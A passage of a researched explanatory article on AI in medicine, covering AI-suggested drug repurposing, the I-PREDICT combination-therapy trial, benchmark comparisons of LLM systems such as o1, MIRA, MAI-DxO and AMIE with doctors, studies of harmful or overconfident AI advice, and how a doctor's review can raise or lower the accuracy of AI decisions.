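This case provides no evidence about drug combinations, because adalimumab is one drug. Doctors also don't usually class the illness as a cancer, though they sometimes treat it with chemotherapy drugs (Fajgenbaum, who has it himself, once received seven of these at once). Ferrero and Ragaini (2021), in *Dichotomic response to interleukin-6 blockade in idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease*, call it a lymphoproliferative disorder, which means that certain white blood cells multiply abnormally.

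Both doctors also have ties to Every Cure. Fajgenbaum runs it, and UBC Faculty of Medicine's *Precision medicine finds lifesaving treatment for rare inflammatory disease* lists Chen as a member of Every Cure's scientific advisory board, which Greco reports Chen joined after this case. These ties affect which patients the public hears about, but they are no reason to doubt the remission, which the two doctors described in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

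### What two recoveries can show

A single patient can be good evidence if doctors know what would have happened without the treatment. People with several failing organs and no treatment left rarely improve in a week. A disease that has come back every few months for two years rarely stays away for the next two. These recoveries are decent evidence that the drugs *can* work.

Stopping the injections, waiting for a relapse and starting them again would give Chen stronger evidence, but it would be too dangerous because the patient's last relapse nearly killed him. *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine* describes trials of this kind within one person, often with the treatments in random order and the patient unaware of which is which. Researchers run them for conditions other than cancer.

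One patient's recovery doesn't show how often a drug works. Ferrero and Ragaini treated two patients with the same form of Castleman disease by blocking interleukin-6, another inflammatory protein. In one, the symptoms cleared quickly and the swollen lymph nodes shrank completely. The other didn't respond to two different interleukin-6 blockers. A reader who saw only the first patient's report would greatly overrate the treatment.

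Publication bias can have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose that doctors give an ineffective drug to 40 dying patients, and that 5% of such patients recover anyway, perhaps because an earlier treatment takes effect late. On average two will recover, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If doctors write up only the recoveries, the journals will contain one or two remarkable but only apparent successes. To tell this from a real effect, researchers need to know how many people took the drug.

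For AI-suggested drugs, that number isn't public. Fajgenbaum said in his TED talk that he and his colleagues had advanced 14 repurposed treatments. Most of the patients he described did well, including one who recovered on the team's next treatment after its earlier ones had failed. But he guessed to Radiolab that for any given disease there is only a 10% to 20% chance that some existing drug would work, and a much lower chance that anyone would find it in time. He would prefer proper studies done in advance to last-minute attempts, which he calls "Hail Marys."

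Adalimumab may never get the trial it needs for approval in Castleman disease. Chen told Greco that the trial would cost tens of millions of dollars, for a drug that fewer than 100 patients a year in North America would take. Fajgenbaum's team planned its next trial in the disease around a different drug, a JAK1/2 inhibitor. A much cheaper step would be a public register in which doctors enter each AI-suggested treatment before the first dose and later report the result, good or bad. The register would at least show how many patients had been given AI-suggested treatments, a number that is now missing.

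### Combinations chosen by a tumor board

In the I-PREDICT trial at the University of California San Diego, doctors gave untested drug combinations to many patients and counted all of them in the results. The trial did not test AI. A molecular tumor board suggested the drugs after each patient's tumor was sequenced. *Personalized Combination Therapies Yield Better Cancer Outcomes*, Collins's account of the trial's first results, lists oncologists, pharmacologists, geneticists, surgeons and others on the board. Each patient's own doctor made the final decision, which also depended on insurance, drug availability and the patient's wishes.

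The latest results appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* in 2026. *Further Promise and Potential for Precision Medicine in Oncology* (Narang, 2026) reports that 210 patients with advanced cancers received 157 different regimens. Of these regimens, 103 were personalized combinations for which nobody had established safe doses. About 95% of the patients had a set of genetic alterations that no one else in the trial had.

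Doctors started the new combinations at reduced doses and adjusted them to what each patient could tolerate. Over the first six months, about 57% of patients had no change in dose, 36% had mostly reductions and 8% had increases. Severe or life-threatening side effects occurred in 6.5% of patients on the new combinations, compared with 15.5% of those on established regimens.

The figures suggest that a careful team can give untested combinations without harming large numbers of people, which was far from obvious beforehand. They don't show that untested combinations are safer, because doctors decided who got which kind of treatment, and the lower starting doses probably account for much of the difference.

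The investigators measured how well the drugs fitted each tumor with a matching score:

matching score = (alterations that the drugs target ÷ all alterations found in the tumor) × 100%

HealthDay (2026) gives the median number of harmful alterations per tumor as five. If a patient's tumor has five and the drugs target two, the score is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. Adding a drug that targets a third would raise it to 60%. Collins mentions further calculations, but this is the main idea. The score counts alterations but does not account for how much each one drives the cancer or how well the drug blocks it.

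Patients with higher scores did better. In the first group, which Collins describes, half of the patients with scores above 50% had a remission or at least six months without the cancer growing, compared with 22% of those with low scores or no matched drugs. In the 2026 results, patients with higher scores lived longer, and the number of drugs made no difference.

*Molecular profiling of advanced malignancies guides first-line N-of-1 treatments* (Sicklick, Kato and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the trial, reports on 76 treated patients. It found a correlation between the matching score and the time before the cancer grew that looks almost too strong, with an R² of 0.92, where 1 would mean that the score predicted the time perfectly. An R² that high would give the reported P value of 0.01 with only five data points, so the figure presumably relates the averages of a few groups of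 patients, and individual patients will have varied much more.

### Why the matching score may not have lengthened anyone's life

Nobody assigned the scores at random, so patients with high scores may have differed from the others from the start. Fitness is one likely difference, because a fitter patient can tolerate more of the recommended drugs, which raises the score, and would probably live longer on any treatment. *Long-term overall survival and prognostic score predicting survival*, a study of 1,307 patients at another center, found median survival of 9.3 months with matched drugs and 7.3 months without. It also linked poor physical condition and cancer in the liver to shorter survival. Researchers can adjust for these factors if they have recorded them. Narang's list of factors that made no difference in I-PREDICT includes age, sex and number of earlier treatments, but not physical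 condition.

A second problem is that patients have to survive long enough to receive a matched drug. *Challenges and Obstacles in Applying Therapeutical Indications Formulated in Molecular Tumor Boards* describes a trial at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas in which 134 patients had successful genetic tests but got no matched therapy. Of these, 79 died before they could start. Comparing the matched patients with this group would make matching look effective even if the drugs were useless. I-PREDICT avoids most of this bias because its analysis covers patients who received treatment, but doctors may still need extra weeks to obtain several drugs, and the sickest patients may not live that long.

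The formula may be a third reason that high scores go with long survival. A drug that hits one alteration scores 50% in a tumor with two alterations and 12.5% in a tumor with eight. If tumors with fewer alterations also grow more slowly, patients with high scores will tend to live longer even if the drugs have no effect.

It's still quite possible that matching works. The argument for targeting several alterations at once is reasonable, and the results in three reports have been in the same direction. Jason Sicklick, who leads the work, told Narang that the team is developing a randomized trial to compare matching with standard care.

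### What an oncologist can check

Some patients now bring untested drug combinations to their doctors. In The ASCO Post's *I Used AI to Supplement My Oncology Care*, a man with AL amyloidosis, another rare plasma cell disorder, describes building a team of AI agents to act as his specialists. His oncologist had recommended the standard four drugs, and the agents reviewed his bone marrow results. According to MDLinx's *The patient-built AI that changed a myeloma treatment plan*, the patient, Brown, took the AI's plan to several specialists. He then started daratumumab and venetoclax, an off-label pair that has not had full clinical trials. He has since turned the software into an app.

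An oncologist who receives a plan like this can first check that the cited papers exist and support the plan's claims. If the plan combines two drugs, this includes checking whether the patients in a paper took both drugs together or only one.

Doctors can next check whether the drug's mechanism fits the patient. Venetoclax blocks a protein that keeps some cancer cells alive, and in plasma cell disorders it works best when chromosomes 11 and 14 have swapped pieces. A standard test shows whether a patient's cells have this change. If they don't, the main argument for the drug is much weaker, however good the references are.

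The next check is for drug interactions. Certain antifungal drugs and antibiotics slow the liver enzyme that breaks down venetoclax, and can raise its level in the blood several times over. A pharmacist can find such an interaction in minutes, and can also see whether two drugs share a side effect, such as lowering the number of white blood cells that fight infection.

The drug must also suit the patient's other health problems. Lenalidomide and bortezomib are both common myeloma drugs, but lenalidomide builds up when the kidneys fail because they normally clear it, and bortezomib doesn't. For someone in Coates's condition, a doctor could use that difference to choose between two drugs with nearly identical scores. Before prescribing adalimumab, the doctor would test for dormant tuberculosis, which TNF inhibitors like it can reactivate.

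If the plan passes, the doctor can still limit the harm in case it is wrong. In I-PREDICT, doctors started with low doses and increased them as patients tolerated them. But a dose that is too low may not work, and a patient like Coates has no time for a slow increase. The doctor and patient can also agree on stopping rules before the first dose. They might set a date for the first scan, the side effects that would end treatment, and the amount of growth that counts as failure (trials commonly use a 20% increase in the combined diameter of the measured tumors). It's best to write these rules down early, because once treatment starts, both will badly want it to be working.

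The doctor cannot tell from any of this whether the combination will work. For example, in 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned about a myeloma trial in which doctors had added venetoclax to bortezomib and a steroid. The mechanism was sound and venetoclax delayed the cancer's return, but 41 of the 194 patients who took it had died (21%), compared with 11 of the 97 on a placebo (11%). Doctors had checked everything they could, but it took a randomized trial to find the extra deaths.

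Experts are better at rejecting bad ideas than at recognizing good ones. Fajgenbaum told Radiolab that another drug-repurposing platform had put car exhaust among its top five treatments for Castleman disease. Any doctor would reject that. But Chen thought adalimumab was too weak and Gao feared that his combination was too dangerous, and if either had let his doubts stop him, his patient would probably have died. The New York Times article also quotes Christine Colvis of the US National Institutes of Health, who said that doctors find some AI suggestions too risky to try and others reasonable. Before treatment, a doctor can establish little more than whether a suggestion is reasonable.

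### A trial of AI-chosen combinations

A useful trial would compare two ways of choosing drugs, because there will never be enough patients to test each combination. *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine* says of I-PREDICT that when every patient gets a different regimen, researchers are evaluating the matching strategy, not the regimens themselves.

For each patient, the AI and a tumor board would separately propose a treatment and record it. A pharmacist would check both proposals for dangerous doses and interactions without knowing which was which. The researchers would then randomly assign the patient to one of the two treatments. They would count survival from the day of assignment and include every patient, even those who died before their first dose, because leaving out early deaths could make either side look better. The specialists reading the scans wouldn't know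 whether the AI or the board had chosen the drugs.

People with dozens of different rare cancers could join the same trial, which would overcome much of the shortage of patients. Suppose that the board's choices controlled the cancer for six months in 30% of patients and the AI's choices in 45%. The researchers would need about 160 patients in each group, or 320 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 1.5 times as many as I-PREDICT treated. If the AI and the board agreed on half of the patients, the researchers would have to recruit about 640, because only the patients on whom they disagreed could show which chooses better.

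They would also have to use the same version of the AI throughout, even if a better one came out a year into the trial. Otherwise the result would come from a mixture of versions, and a doctor couldn't know which one was responsible for it.

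## At which medical tasks does AI now outperform doctors?

Most diagnoses and many treatment plans have a right answer that is known or that experts can agree on, so researchers can give the same cases to an AI and to doctors and compare their scores. In the best-known comparisons from 2025 and 2026, the AI usually scored higher. Its clearest leads are in naming a diagnosis from written information and in writing thorough treatment plans. But almost all of the patients were actors, invented, or real people whom doctors had already treated, so the scores measure the quality of the answers, not whether patients recovered.

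### Past patients and written cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) describes six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers took text straight from each record at three points: on arrival at triage, after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. o1 and two attending physicians each used this text to write a differential diagnosis. Two other attendings graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

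At triage, o1 named the exact diagnosis or something very close for 51 of the 76 patients (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the two doctors. All three improved as more information came in, and the gap narrowed. By admission, o1 was right for 62 patients and the better doctor for 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI's lead was therefore largest when the least information was available. But as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, triage decisions are often about who needs treatment first, who should stay in the hospital and what to do immediately. Guessing the final diagnosis isn't an emergency doctor's main aim at that stage. The scoring also gives no credit for ranking an unlikely but deadly condition high. The two doctors in the experiment were internists, who don't usually do triage.

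Another experiment tested how well o1-preview, an early version of o1, identified dangerous conditions in a set of teaching cases. It listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than attending physicians, residents or the older GPT-4. On the same set, however, its written reasoning received a perfect mark 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 out of 80 for the attending physicians.

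The widest gap was in management reasoning. On five written cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for 46 doctors using their usual reference materials. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter about the paper, argued that this gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better than the doctors. If a scoring scheme gives points for each sensible step, a model that writes down every step will beat a busy doctor who writes down the two that matter most. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4 also tends to write long answers and scored only 42%. A more basic problem is that there were only five cases, so one or two that happened to suit the model would change the result a lot.

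On six older diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97% and doctors 74%, but with so few cases the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those cases had never been public, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them. Memorization is a bigger worry with the 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the researchers also used. o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 78% of these and ranked it first in 52%. It did slightly worse on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%) than on earlier ones (79.8%), but that difference could also be due to chance.

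### Systems that gather the information themselves

In all of those evaluations, someone else had already questioned the patient and chosen at least the early medical tests. Ferber and colleagues (2026) built an agent called MIRA to do that work too. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record system, where it can question the patient, order blood tests and scans, read the results, and write a plan that includes prescriptions, surgery or admission. It has more than 85,000 possible actions.

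The team tested MIRA on more than 500 past emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. A second AI played each patient and revealed only what the record contained. Doctors worked through 311 of the cases under the same conditions. In those cases, MIRA's diagnosis matched the recorded one 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and specialists. MIRA did best on appendicitis (98.6%) and worst on pneumonia (72.4%), which the doctors also found hard.

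Reviewers who didn't know the source of each plan found no dangerous drug interactions in MIRA's plans. MIRA also didn't send home anyone who needed hospital care, though a system that admitted everyone would do as well on that measure. For a small share of patients, it recommended care that didn't follow best practice. The cases covered only eight categories of disease, and the doctors worked in Germany, where emergency departments run differently. MIMIC-IV may also have been in the training data of the LLMs MIRA uses.

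*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases to test doctors and AI systems, including Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case involves a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and who hasn't improved on antibiotics. At each step, the doctor or AI can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. An LLM called the gatekeeper has the full case and releases a finding only in response to a specific request.

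Players often ordered tests that the real patient never had. At first the gatekeeper replied "not available," but this revealed that they were on the wrong track, so the researchers had it invent a plausible result instead. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate. Another LLM judged the final diagnoses, and its verdicts agreed well with those of physicians who graded a sample.

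MAI-DxO makes one LLM play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would add little, and one checks the others for mistakes. In the 2025 preprint, MAI-DxO reached about 80% accuracy with OpenAI's o3, compared with 20% for doctors who had a median of 12 years' experience and could not look anything up.

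In the peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, the doctors could use reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) gives the scores as 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for the doctors. On 325 newly added emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. Access to references probably explains part of the doctors' improvement from 20% to 36%.

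The preprint also compared costs. Without the five roles, o3 was right 78.6% of the time but ordered about $7,850 of care per case, more than two and a half times the doctors' $2,963. MAI-DxO brought this down to $2,397 with no loss of accuracy. Extra tests can also harm patients, since a biopsy can cause bleeding and a false alarm can lead to another biopsy.

### Consultations with patient actors

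Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) converses with patients. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025), actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, including some about its manner with patients. In a follow-up by Saab and colleagues (2026), actors could also send skin photos, heart tracings and documents, and AMIE again did better on most measures.

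A third study, published in *Nature* at the same time as MIRA, covered treatment over several visits. This version of AMIE has one agent that chats and a slower one that checks the case against medical guidelines. Google compared it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 cases. According to The Decoder, specialists judged AMIE's overall plan at the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases, and the doctors' in 72%. AMIE only matched the doctors on treatment decisions. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh who was not involved, said many of the advantages in these studies were in the precision and completeness of the plans, and differences in clinical correctness were less clear.

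The table collects the main comparisons of AI alone with doctors alone.

| Study | Task | Doctors | Model | AI | Doctors' score | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Diagnosis at triage, 76 past patients | 2 attendings | o1 | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% | Scored on the final diagnosis, which is not the main job at triage |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Management, 5 written cases | 46 | o1-preview | 89% | 34% | Very few cases |
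| Brodeur and colleagues | Diagnosis, 6 written cases | 25 | o1-preview | 97% | 74% | Difference not significant |
| Tu and colleagues | Text consultation, 159 acted scenarios | 20 in primary care | AMIE | Higher on 30 of 32 measures | – | Doctors not used to text chat |
| AMIE treatment study | Plan at first visit, 100 acted cases | 21 in primary care | AMIE (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 95% | 72% | Scored against written guidelines |
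| Ferber and colleagues | Diagnosis, 311 past emergency cases | 4 specialists | MIRA (GPT-4o, o1-preview) | 87.8% | 78.1% | Eight disease categories, AI patients |
| MAI-DxO | Diagnosis, 304 published puzzles | Generalists with references | MAI-DxO (GPT-5) | 83.2% | 36.1% | No specialists or teams |
| MAI-DxO | Diagnosis, 325 emergency cases | Generalists with references | MAI-DxO | 80.3% | 46.8% | Simulation |

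### What the tests leave out

None of these systems examined patients. When a patient's record includes a rigid abdomen, a doctor has pressed on it, recognized the stiffness and judged it worth recording. MIRA's score on appendicitis therefore partly reflects the skill of the people who examined those patients. A system that had to rely on patients' descriptions of their own pain would probably do worse, especially since real emergency patients may give less orderly answers than MIRA's simulated ones did.

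Brodeur and colleagues tested AI only on text, and they note that doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds. AI is starting to handle some of this. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) had an LLM manage four simulated emergencies in real time, using text, audio and scans. It stabilized the virtual patients and solved complex cases. They compared the LLM mainly with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students, and also with an expert emergency doctor, so the study mostly shows how it compares with beginners.

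Neither the Boston emergency experiment nor the AMIE study tested how well AI can search a patient's records. The Boston experiment used real, unedited text, which makes it stronger than most, but the doctor and the AI both received the relevant text at set moments. The AMIE patients were actors with a script and no past records. On a ward, someone has to decide which of several hundred old notes to open, and may find that two of them conflict about the patient's allergies.

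Text chat puts doctors at a disadvantage because they normally talk to patients in person or on the phone. An LLM can write three careful, sympathetic paragraphs in seconds, while a doctor would need several minutes to type them and would probably send one line instead. This difference in speed may partly explain why AMIE received higher ratings for its manner.

The doctors in the MAI-DxO comparison also worked without colleagues. The journal publishes these cases because they are hard, and in a hospital such patients usually go to specialists or a whole team. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that neither specialists nor teams took part. A general practitioner who gets 36% of these cases right alone would correctly refer most of them to someone else, but the comparison did not allow referrals.

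Puzzles also favor an AI that readily suspects rare diseases, because nearly every patient in them has something unusual. Suppose that one in 1,000 patients with some common complaint has a rare disease, and that an AI suspects it in 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Among 100,000 patients, it would rightly suspect the disease in 90 people and wrongly in 4,995. Its score on published puzzles would look excellent, but in a clinic about 55 people would have needless tests for each person correctly found to have the disease.

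### Harmful and overconfident advice

Average scores can also hide rare but serious mistakes. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), by Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, tested 20 LLMs and four medical search tools on 1,100 tasks in ten specialties, built from questions that primary care doctors send to specialists. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions for how much they would help or harm. Following the worst system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases (22.2% in an earlier version with 31 LLMs). The medical tools generally did better than the general-purpose LLMs.

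More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For example, an LLM might correctly advise iron tablets for an older man with anemia but leave out the examination that would find bowel cancer. A supervising doctor who reads the answer will agree with every line, and can catch the error only by thinking of the examination independently.

Patients who consult chatbots themselves face similar risks. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions unsafe. It also cites work by Nasser in which different LLMs scoring the same answers showed almost no agreement, with a coefficient of 0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers therefore still need people to judge harm. MAI-DxO's automated judge did much better, but it only had to decide whether two diagnoses matched.

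These harm figures don't show that doctors are safer, since doctors omit things too. LLMs show a more direct weakness when a case changes. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy et al., 2025) used an exam called a script concordance test. Each question describes a patient, a possible diagnosis and one new fact, and the test-taker rates how far the fact should shift their opinion of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). For Abdulnour's patient with pneumonia, the diagnosis would be a new streptococcal infection, and the new fact would be that the same test was also positive a few months earlier.

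The scoring allows for disagreement among experts:

credit = experts who chose that answer ÷ experts who chose the most popular answer

If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2, an answer of −1 earns full credit, 0 earns half and −2 earns a sixth. On 750 such questions, the best of the ten LLMs, o3, scored about 68%. The LLMs often matched medical students but scored below senior residents and attendings. They chose the extreme answers too often and 0 too rarely, which means they treated weak or irrelevant facts as important.

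Rao and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a study that M3 Global Research summarizes. They found that LLMs tended to settle on a diagnosis too early, while the evidence was still uncertain. An LLM can list the right disease more often than a doctor and still be worse at judging how much the next test result should count. o1's strong triage results are consistent with this, because the graders scored its list without assessing how sure it should have been. It also got about a third of the triage cases wrong.

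### Results with newer models

Developers have since replaced nearly all of the models in the table. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, by Brodeur and colleagues, first appeared as a preprint in December 2024. *Science* published the paper 16 months later, without "superhuman" in the title. By then, OpenAI was already selling newer models. The script concordance results are also old, and current LLMs may be less prone to extreme answers.

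The best systems today would probably score higher on these tests, but two results suggest that designs like AMIE's add less to stronger models. When Google's researchers applied AMIE's design to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of its advantage over the plain model disappeared, according to The Decoder. The newer model could already do much of what the design had made the older one do. MAI-DxO partly fits this pattern. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the difficult cases from 46.4% to nearly 69%, but added only about four points to GPT-5, which scored 78.9% alone.

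GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is an exception. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that on the difficult cases it scored 72% alone, below the older GPT-5, and nearly 87% with MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases it scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO. A hospital that updates the model inside a medical tool should therefore test the tool again, because the new version may not be better at every task.

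### AMIE with real patients

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess have also tested AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 98 patients with urgent but non-emergency problems chatted with it from home before seeing their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that no conversation needed a safety stop, though the supervisors flagged one hallucination and clarified clinical points in five cases. Zero stops in 98 conversations is still consistent with a true stop rate of about 3%.

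AMIE listed the patient's eventual diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and in its top seven in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. Graders who compared the management plans without knowing their source found the doctors' more practical and cost-effective. The comparison isn't quite fair to AMIE, which had neither the full medical record nor a physical examination, but a chatbot talking to patients at home would work under the same conditions. One clinician worried that seeing lymphoma on the list had made a patient anxious.

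The doctors read AMIE's report before 44 of the visits and said it had helped them prepare for 33 of them. This was only their opinion, and the study had no comparison group to show whether the report changed anyone's health. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that Google's parent company paid for the study. The clinic excluded emergencies, known pregnancies, psychiatric complaints and people who didn't speak English.

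One physician monitored AMIE's chats with these patients, and another provided their care. Other studies in real clinics, including a trial in Kenya, have examined clinicians using AI, and Utah's prescribing pilots are only beginning to let software act without approval. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on consenting patients alongside their normal treatment and compare its recommendations with their doctors' decisions. That study will also take place at Beth Israel Deaconess, which supplied the emergency cases for Brodeur and colleagues and the records in MIMIC-IV. Much of what researchers know about AI and doctors comes from this one Boston teaching hospital, and results could be quite different at a small clinic with older records and fewer specialists.

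## Does a doctor's review make an AI's decisions better or worse?

A doctor who reviews an AI's decisions can correct its mistakes, but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Three numbers decide whether the review helps. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the doctor corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and overturns a share *f* of its right ones. Then:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

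Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right, and a doctor reviewing them corrects half of the 100 errors. If the doctor also overturns 3% of the right answers, 27 good decisions are lost and 50 are gained, so 923 end up right. If the doctor instead overturns 10% of the right answers, 90 are lost and only 860 end up right. The doctor catches the same number of errors in both cases, but in the second, more patients would get the right decision without the review.

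Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is larger than af, which means that:

c/f > a/(1 − a)

For review to help when an AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor must be more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. At 97%, the required ratio is about 32, so a doctor who corrects half of the errors can overturn only about 1.5% of the right answers before review does more harm than good. A doctor whose skills haven't changed can therefore go from helpful to harmful because the AI improved. In general, review helps as long as the AI's accuracy is below c/(c + f), where c is the share of wrong answers the doctor corrects and f is the share of right answers the doctor overturns.

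An error counts toward c only if the doctor both notices it and finds the right answer. In management reasoning, replacing one good plan with another does no damage, so counting every override would overstate f.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The doctor who overturns 10% corrects 50 errors and adds 90. If the 50 are mostly dangerous drug interactions and the 90 are mostly unneeded blood tests, patients are better off with the review, even though accuracy fell from 90% to 86%. The review does more good than harm if the corrected errors are on average more than 1.8 times as harmful as the added ones (90 ÷ 50). Conversely, the doctor who overturns 3% does net harm if the 27 added errors are on average about twice as harmful as the 50 corrected ones.

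### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Automation bias, accepting a machine's wrong answer because the machine gave it, lowers c. Researchers can measure this bias by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggested grades that the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right grade only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 46%.

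Those results give rough values for the formula. For the most experienced radiologists, c was about 0.46 and f about 0.18, so their review would improve an AI that was right less than 72% of the time and worsen one that was right more often. For the least experienced, the threshold was about 49%. Neighboring grades on this scale are hard to tell apart, which makes f look large, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Still, c was low even though these were specialists doing the kind of work they do every day.

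Other experiments have found the same weakness. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of sudden breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A normal AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which part of the X-ray the biased model had relied on didn't significantly help, even though some of the highlighted areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

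Training in AI doesn't seem to fully protect doctors from errors in its advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI. Doctors who received ChatGPT's normal advice scored about 85% on six cases. Those who received advice with errors planted in three of the cases scored about 73%.

The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a correct answer because a machine gave it. This raises f. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), algorithm aversion appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts.

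A hospital can't fix both failings by telling doctors to be more skeptical. Skeptical doctors will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and a highly accurate AI gives far more right answers than wrong ones. Anything that makes wrong answers look different from right ones helps.

### Doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone

Three randomized studies have compared doctors with and without an AI and also reported the AI's score when it worked alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors, half of them using GPT-4, had an hour to work through up to six diagnostic cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) describes a similar trial with 92 doctors and five management cases. In the third study (McDuff and colleagues, 2025),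 as summarized in the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), 20 internists listed possible diagnoses for 302 published cases.

The last column of the table is the share of the gap between doctors and AI that the doctors closed by using the AI.

| Study | What the score measures | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Points for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
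| Goh and colleagues, management | Points for management decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Right diagnosis among the top ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

Doctors with AI scored higher than doctors without it in every study, but never higher than the AI alone. In the diagnosis trial, the difference between doctors with and without AI could easily be due to chance.

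However, none of these studies quite tests supervision. A supervisor receives a finished decision and approves or changes it, but these doctors had to question the AI themselves to get its help. In the diagnosis trial, the researchers gave GPT-4 each full case with a prompt they had refined beforehand. The doctors asked whatever they liked, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM at most once. Some of the 16-point gap between the doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone probably reflects how people used chatbots in late 2023.

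Doctors may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial did not test any of these explanations. It adds that the result is compatible with a modest benefit from the AI, since the plausible range ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The AI's lead over unaided doctors is also uncertain, since it came from three runs on six cases and had a plausible range of 2 to 30 points.

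The management trial looks more favorable to doctors working with AI. Doctors using GPT-4 scored nearly as well as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which Goh and colleagues suggest may have given them time to reflect. But the scoring gave points for acceptable answers and deducted none for wrong ones. A doctor gained nothing by removing a dangerous suggestion, so the trial could not detect the main benefit people expect from a supervisor.

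The near tie also disappeared with a later model. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports that o1-preview, which far outscored doctors on five management cases, also scored 41.9 points higher than doctors using GPT-4. The researchers didn't give any doctors o1-preview, so nobody knows how well doctors using it would have scored.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern when they combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is to be expected, because people who are weaker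 than the AI at a task usually also have trouble telling when it is wrong.

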